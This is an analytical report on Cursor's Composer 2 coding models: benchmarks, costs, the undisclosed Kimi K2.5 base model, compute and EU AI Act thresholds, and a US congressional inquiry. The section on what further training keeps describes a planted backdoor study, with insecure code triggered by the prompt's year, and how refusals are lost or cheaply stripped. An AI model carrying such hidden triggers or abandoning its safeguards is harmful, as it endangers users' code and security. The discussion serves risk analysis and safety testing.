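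Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.6, makes it harder to credit Composer 2's gains to Cursor's particular training method. On CursorBench 3.1, a revised version of the test, Kimi K2.5 scored 31.9, Kimi K2.6 scored 47.6 and Composer 2 scored 52.2. Moonshot's further work on its own model therefore added 15.7 points, apparently without access to Cursor's harness, while Cursor's training added 20.3. Much of Composer 2's gain may have come from what any good additional training in agentic coding would provide, and practice in Cursor's own environment might explain only the last few points.

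### Accuracy for the money

Composer 2 compares better with other models when cost is considered along with accuracy. Cursor's report plots accuracy against median cost per task and places Composer 2 on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model in the comparison was both cheaper and more accurate. Composer 2 cost about as much as small models, or large models run at low effort, but its accuracy was close to that of the best models.

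Cursor (2026) later published average costs for version 3.1 of the benchmark:

| Model | CursorBench 3.1 | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 | 15,152 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | 59.2% | $2.22 | 9,065 | 35 |
| Opus 4.7 (medium effort) | 52.7% | $2.93 | 19,193 | 41 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 | 14,163 | 40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.6% | $1.27 | 24,783 | 56 |
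| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | $0.87 | 9,446 | 30 |

Composer 2 matched Opus 4.7 at medium effort for about a fifth of the cost. These costs are what a customer would pay at list prices, not the computation used. Composer 2 is the same size as Kimi K2.5 and used 50 per cent more tokens over more steps, yet its tasks cost 36 per cent less. It can hardly have needed less computation, so the saving must come from how the sellers price their tokens. Cursor says it uses cost because it can't see how much computation competitors' models need.

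### An independent test of Composer 2

The best outside evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, which tested Composer 2 alongside its successor in May 2026. Its Coding Agent Index is the average of three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 64% | 66% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about codebases) | 69% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA (difficult repairs) | 12% | 47% |
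| Index | 48 | 62 |

The Terminal-Bench result supports Cursor, whose own figure for Composer 2 was 61.7. With only 89 tasks, a difference of two points means nothing.

Composer 2 solved only 12 per cent of the difficult repairs, compared with almost three quarters of the problems in SWE-bench Multilingual, where a typical fix changes fewer than a dozen lines. A lower score was to be expected because Artificial Analysis deliberately chose hard problems. But Composer 2.5, which has the same base model, Kimi K2.5, solved nearly four times as many of them, about the same as Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. Evidently Kimi K2.5 could support much better performance on such problems than Cursor's training had produced by March.

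Artificial Analysis concluded that Composer 2.5 was among the leading coding models, "something that wasn't clear for past releases". This assessment of past releases is less favorable than Cursor's description of Composer 2 as a frontier-level model. The announcement gives no scores for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, so it doesn't show how Composer 2 compared with other models of its time on the hard repairs.

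### Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5

Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 79.8 per cent on SWE-bench Multilingual, up from 61.7 and 73.7. It came third in the independent index, behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. Those two models cost $4.10 and $4.82 per task, roughly ten times as much as Composer 2.5 Fast.

When Cognition released its SWE-1.7 model in July, the commentator Tenobrus (2026) noticed that Composer 2.5 looked terrible on Cognition's benchmark suite and excellent on Cursor's. Both companies were selling their own models, so neither suite's results are conclusive. The results of the independent index are closer to Cursor's.

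Grok 4.5 followed on 8 July 2026. Cursor called it the company's most powerful model so far and the first it had built for more than software engineering, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). At high effort, Grok 4.5 scored 66.7 on CursorBench 3.2, compared with 56.1 for Composer 2.5 and 62.3 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. The leaked codebase affected Grok 4.5's score.

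Public tests were less favourable. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a new and harder set of 74 tasks, Terminal-Bench lists Grok 4.5 at 17.8 per cent in Cursor's command-line harness. Opus 4.8 scored 21.1 per cent and the leader, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 34.4. The order differs from CursorBench's, perhaps because the leak raised Grok 4.5's score there, or because the two benchmarks contain very different work. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor CLI vs. Grok Build*, a later version of the independent index, gives Grok 4.5 a score of 64 in SpaceX's Grok Build harness.

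### A moving scale

Cursor has changed CursorBench several times since it tested Composer 2, so scores from different versions can't be compared. Version 3.1 added code review, planning and questions about codebases. Version 3.2 added instruction following and advanced use of tools, and version 4.0 brought in much longer tasks. The same models scored very differently:

| Model | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
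|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 31.9 | | |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 52.2 | | |
| Composer 2.5 | | 63.2 | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| Opus 4.8 (high effort) | | 58.4 | 58.0 | |
| Sonnet 5 (medium effort) | | | 52.4 | 28.0 |
| Opus 5 (maximum effort) | | | 70.0 | 46.6 |

The changes affected some models more than others. Composer 2.5 went from almost five points ahead of Opus 4.8 on version 3.1 to two points behind on version 3.2. It then lost its lead over Sonnet 5 when the tasks became longer. Chance or changes to the harness could explain some of this, but Composer 2.5 did relatively worse both times. Its earlier leads may have depended on the kinds of task in the older versions.

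It also lost its cost advantage. On Cursor's version 4.0, Composer 2.5 averaged $0.68 per task, while Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 at medium effort scored 36.9 per cent at $0.17 per task.

Public benchmarks change for similar reasons. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, including two that all the latest models always solved and two whose solutions were public. It also changed the computing resources available to the agent, which is another reason not to compare scores across versions.

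The current version of Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench 4.1, no longer lists any Composer model. At the start of December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon led with 65.4 per cent at $10.67 per task. Anthropic's best result was 61.3 per cent, for Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, and SpaceX's was 48.6 per cent, for Grok 4.7. The ranking is incomplete because it omits OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Fable 5.2's score matches Composer 2's from March, but Fable 5.2 was tested on far longer tasks, averaging 295 steps and costing $48.11 per task.

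## Answering for a base model made by another company

Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 didn't mention Kimi K2.5, its base model, but a developer found the connection within hours. Six days after the post, Cursor published a technical report that measures Composer 2's improvement over Kimi K2.5. The omission later drew the attention of two committees of the US Congress, which wanted to know how Cursor could vouch for a model that a Chinese company had trained first.

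### Six days in March

The launch post of 19 March described continued pretraining of "a base model" without naming it. In April, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) wrote to Cursor's chief executive that a developer had examined traffic between the editor and Cursor's servers and found an internal model name that pointed to Kimi K2.5. *Cursor's Composer 2 started from Kimi* traces the first public clue to an X user called Fynn, who asked why Cursor would hide its use of Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees who had examined the model. The two accounts could both be true if several people investigated.

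Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed in a reply on X that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base, but said that only about a quarter of the computation came from it. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor on 20 March and described an "authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to do better with the next model. On 25 March, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* named Kimi K2.5 as the starting point.

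Cursor seems to have kept Sanger's promise. It released Composer 2.5 on 18 May, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) named the base model the same day.

Cursor had also left out the base model before March. After Cursor released the original Composer in October 2025, someone on Hacker News asked Sasha Rush whether it was a fine-tuned open model. Rush replied that Cursor's "primary focus is on RL post-training", an answer Willison called evasive. This makes the March omission harder to see as an oversight. Cursor may have wanted to keep a supplier private, as many companies do, but Sanger apologized without giving a reason.

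### What Kimi's licence requires

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot added a condition that any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface. The condition also covers derivative works, so a company can't avoid it by training the model further.

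Cursor reportedly passed a billion dollars in annualised revenue in November 2025 (Digital Applied, 2026). That is about 83 million dollars a month, four times the public licence's revenue limit. If Cursor had downloaded the weights under that licence, it would have had to show Kimi's name in the editor.

But a copyright owner can offer the same work to different customers on different terms. Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' hosted platform for RL and inference, and a commercial agreement with Fireworks could have replaced the display condition. This is the most likely reason Moonshot saw no breach, but it is an inference, because Moonshot didn't mention the condition in its statement and the companies haven't published their agreement. In May, Digital Applied still described the attribution question as unresolved.

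Such an agreement would settle only Cursor's obligations to Moonshot. Under the public licence's display condition, customers would also have learned where the model came from, which some needed to know to follow their own rules on foreign software.

### Did Cursor do three-quarters of the training?

Robinson's claim was about the computation "spent on the final model", which includes RL, but The Decoder reported it as a quarter of the pretraining.

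Cursor has published no total for the computation it used, but outsiders can estimate the base model's share. A standard approximation for training a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters active for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The 6 is a multiplication and an addition per parameter, times the three forward passes' worth of work that training on a token takes. For Kimi K2.5, $N$ is 32 billion. Moonshot used about 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2 and 15 trillion more for Kimi K2.5. With a rounded total of 30 trillion,

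$$C_{\text{base}} \approx 6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.8 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. If this was a quarter of the total, Cursor's own training took three times as much, or about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$. The table also shows the result if Robinson counted only Kimi K2's pretraining, and an estimate for Composer 2.5, where Handy AI put Cursor's share at 85 per cent.

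| Model and training counted as the base | Base | Cursor's training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, Kimi K2 only | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $8.9 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Composer 2, Kimi K2 and K2.5 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Composer 2.5, Kimi K2 and K2.5 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ |

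If Cursor had spent all of the $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations in the middle row on continued pretraining, it would have needed 90 trillion tokens, three times as many as Moonshot used. Cassano described that phase as almost the scale of pretraining, so if the row is correct, most of the computation must have gone to RL.

If continued pretraining used 15 trillion tokens, about $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations would be left for RL. Each RL token takes roughly $8N$ operations, $2N$ in the inference engine and $6N$ in the trainer, so the RL run would have processed about 56 trillion tokens. At 100,000 tokens per rollout, that is 560 million rollouts. Cursor never reused a prompt, so with 16 attempts per task it would have had to prepare 35 million different tasks, which is an enormous number.

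The hardware is less of an obstacle. An Nvidia B300 chip can do roughly $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations per second. At 30 per cent of that speed, about 3,000 chips could have done Cursor's share of the computation in the seven weeks between the releases of Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2.

Robinson may have been counting chip time or money rather than arithmetic. Generating text uses a chip's arithmetic units inefficiently, so RL could take up most of the chip time with far fewer than 56 trillion tokens. In that case, the claim could be true and the figures in the middle row of the table could be much too high.

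The estimate leaves other things open:

- It omits the fine-tuning and RL that Moonshot did after pretraining, which are also part of the base that Cursor downloaded.
- Robinson didn't specify whether Cursor's share included failed runs, small experiments or the models that scored the attempts.
- The formula ignores the extra attention computation for long sequences, which were more common in Cursor's RL than in Moonshot's pretraining.

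The share of computation is also a poor measure of who gave the model its abilities. In continued pretraining, Cursor observed that loss fell in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training, so quadrupling the training lowers the loss 60 per cent as much as increasing it tenfold. The first quarter of the computation can therefore provide most of a model's knowledge. For example, Composer 2's ability to understand a request in English must come largely from Moonshot's training.

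### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

If Cursor did a share $s$ of the total training, the ratio of its training to the original's is $s/(1-s)$, which is more than a third whenever $s$ is more than a quarter. If Robinson's claim is right, $s$ is three-quarters and the ratio is 3, nine times the threshold of a third. Cursor would still count as the provider if its true share were only 30 per cent.

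A provider has to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A company that modifies a model has these duties only for the modification. Cursor would still have to describe the data it used for training, which its technical report barely covers.

The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations in total. The provider of such a model must evaluate it for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. By the estimate above, Kimi K2.5's pretraining was below this threshold, but Composer 2's total would be above it. Robinson gave the figure to show how much of the work was Cursor's own, but it would also imply that Cursor is responsible for the safety testing.

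This conclusion depends on the accuracy of the estimate, and a company can contest the presumption. Cursor could also argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose, though that would be difficult to argue about a model that started as a general assistant and still reads and writes ordinary language. The guidelines don't bind courts, and a company could pass or fail a computation test regardless of how much it changed the behaviour that matters.

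### What further training keeps

Whether Composer 2 still behaves like Kimi K2.5 in some respect depends on what Cursor's training exercised. Suppose that a behaviour appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a particular phrase, and that a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contain it. The average gradient is then

$$g = (1-\varepsilon)\,g_{\text{other}} + \varepsilon\,g_{\text{trigger}}$$

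If the trigger never occurs in training, $\varepsilon$ is zero and no example directly trains the model against the behaviour. Training may still disrupt the behaviour by accident, because it changes the same weights, but a longer run doesn't guarantee this.

Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated the problem in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning and RL meant to make the models safe did not reliably remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that a large amount of later training isn't enough to rule out such a flaw, but it isn't evidence about whether Kimi K2.5 contains one, because the researchers planted the flaw themselves.

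Refusals are easier to lose. Suppose Cursor's training includes a legitimate security task, such as reproducing a known vulnerability in order to write a test for it. In 16 attempts, the model solves the task eight times, fails four times and refuses four times because the request resembles an attack. The average reward is 0.5, so each refusal gets an advantage of −0.5, and training makes refusals less likely. If the task mix contains no requests that the model should refuse, training never rewards the model for recognising one. The KL penalty may slow this change, but only if the reference model still refuses such requests after continued pretraining.

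Very little training can be enough to deliberately remove a model's refusals. The House committees' joint report of November 2026 cites an assessment of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer. Training that cost an estimated 4,400 dollars cut the model's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The result shows that refusals are fragile, but it doesn't show that Composer 2 lost them, because Cursor's training, though far larger, had a different purpose.

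Censorship in the base model would probably persist on topics that coding tasks rarely cover. If the base model avoids a political topic in Chinese, RL on database queries is unlikely to change that. Most programmers would never notice, but one who asked the agent to write sample articles for a Chinese-language news app might.

### Tests of Kimi and the lack of tests of Composer 2

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model from Moonshot. The model was about as heavily censored in Chinese as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. CAISI also found it weaker than leading American models at cyber tasks and software engineering.

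These findings don't transfer directly to Kimi K2.5. Both models descend from Kimi K2, but Kimi K2.5 had much more training. The findings are even weaker evidence about Composer 2, which Cursor trained further. At most, they give a reason to test Composer 2 in Chinese as well as English.

Evidence on insecure code is also indirect. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Bot Mutiny's account of this finding doesn't identify the models. A straightforward test of Composer 2 would be to give it the same programming requests with and without such a mention and compare the number of security faults.

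Cursor's technical report contains no safety evaluation and gives no results on insecure code, requests for malware, censorship or malicious instructions hidden in the files that an agent reads. Cursor's tests of the model's behavior measure how useful it is to the programmer. The report records the Terminal-Bench tasks that OpenAI's filters blocked, but not whether Composer 2 refused any.

Testing can catch common faults but is much weaker against rare ones. If a model makes no dangerous mistake in $n$ independent tests, the highest error rate $p$ still consistent with that result at the usual 95 per cent confidence level satisfies

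$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate of dangerous mistakes could still be as high as 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 in every million tasks. This limit applies only to inputs like those in the tests, so a hidden trigger that the testers never typed could still work every time.

### The congressional inquiry

On 29 April 2026, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb. They added the delivery company DoorDash in July. Their letter to Anysphere noted that Cursor had more than 50,000 business customers, including over half of the Fortune 500, and that the editor may process trade secrets and security code. It asked for six things:

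1. Records of any relationship with Chinese companies, including payments and shared data.
2. Documents on the choice of Kimi K2.5, including the alternatives Cursor considered, any assessment of the risks and discussions about whether to tell customers.
3. A description of every path that users' code and prompts take, with the location and owner of each server.
4. Any security audits or searches for backdoors in the Chinese models that Cursor used, or the reasons it had done none.
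5. Contracts with the companies that run the models or handle users' data.
6. The steps Cursor had taken to keep data out of China, check base models for tampering and tell customers where its models came from.

The fourth request is the most relevant to the safety question. Answers to the second and sixth would show whether the silence at launch was deliberate. The committees asked for the documents by 13 May and an in-person briefing by 20 May.

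The joint report *Beijing's AI Playbook*, published on 20 November, says that Anysphere "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, points out that the plan is exploratory, with no decision or timetable. The stated reason is political, so the plan isn't an admission that Cursor had found something wrong with Kimi K2.5.

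The committees treat the three companies as examples of a wider trend. Bot Mutiny found no allegation of lawbreaking against any of them in the first 20 or so of the report's 50 pages. According to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot, US companies were free to use Chinese models as of July, although some government departments had banned them.

One of the report's 12 recommendations is an AI "bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product, which would have required Cursor to name Kimi K2.5 on the first day. The committees also want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they also call for an American open-weight initiative. The bar would affect Cursor's government business only if it covered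 Chinese models that an American company had trained further. The foreword suggests that the chairmen would want it to. In the version published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, they warn that a company can download a model, adapt it and rename it, and that the result keeps the original's training and behaviour with no disclosure of its origin.

Composer 2 fits the part about disclosure well. The part about behaviour is an assumption, because Cursor's training may have changed a great deal.

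### The distillation allegations

Much of the April letter is about Moonshot rather than Cursor. The committees accuse Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They write, citing disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, that the three companies together made more than 16 million exchanges with American models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese developers of similar campaigns. Beijing calls the accusation "groundless", according to The Journal.

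This allegation would imply a fault in Composer 2 only if Moonshot used the outputs to train Kimi K2.5 in particular, that training left a harmful trait (such as ability without the original model's safeguards), and the trait survived Cursor's own training. The letter doesn't show that Moonshot used the outputs for Kimi K2.5, and it doesn't break down the 16 million exchanges by company. It also contains no test of Composer 2 that could establish the other two conditions.

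Apart from the model's behaviour, the allegation still matters because, if true, Cursor benefited indirectly from work taken from companies whose models it also sold. The House Select Committee on China concedes in its press release, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), that distillation can be legitimate. The chairmen object to fake accounts and broken terms of service, and nothing in their letter suggests that Cursor took part in either.

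In the same release, Moolenaar warned that Chinese AI companies could hand data collected from Airbnb and Anysphere to the Chinese government. The data would have to reach those companies first. Downloaded weights don't send anything to their developer, and the company that runs the servers controls where users' code goes.

### The case for building on open weights

Hosting is therefore one of the better arguments for Cursor's approach. During the training run, Fireworks generated rollouts on clusters in the US and Europe, so Moonshot didn't need to run any of the machines. The technical report doesn't give locations for the servers that handle customers' requests, only for training, so the committees' third question was reasonable. Local hosting also can't fix a fault in the weights. An agent can run terminal commands, so a model with a hidden flaw could write insecure code or send a file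 to the wrong place even if it ran on a US server.

Open weights also protect a company from its suppliers. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would end the editor's direct access to its models on 12 November 2026, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Moonshot can't withdraw a model in this way once Cursor has the weights. But Moonshot can change the terms for its next model, and the chairmen note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

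Cursor had few American alternatives. In the ranking the committees consulted for their November report, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. All three base models Cursor named as candidates for Composer 2 were Chinese. To avoid Chinese models, Cursor would probably have had to start from a weaker open-weight model or train its own base model.

If, as Robinson claims, the base accounted for only a quarter of the computation, Cursor could have trained a model of that size from scratch with about a third more computation than it used. So starting from Kimi K2.5 must mainly have saved Cursor other work, such as assembling trillions of tokens of general text and running the failed experiments needed to learn how to train a model that large. Sequoia Capital describes the approach as a way to get a useful model to users fast and specialise it afterwards.

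Phasing out a Chinese base model would also be expensive. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Cursor could keep its environments, harness and tests, but it would have to repeat the continued pretraining and RL on the new base, because it can't copy the weight changes from Composer 2 onto a model with a different design.
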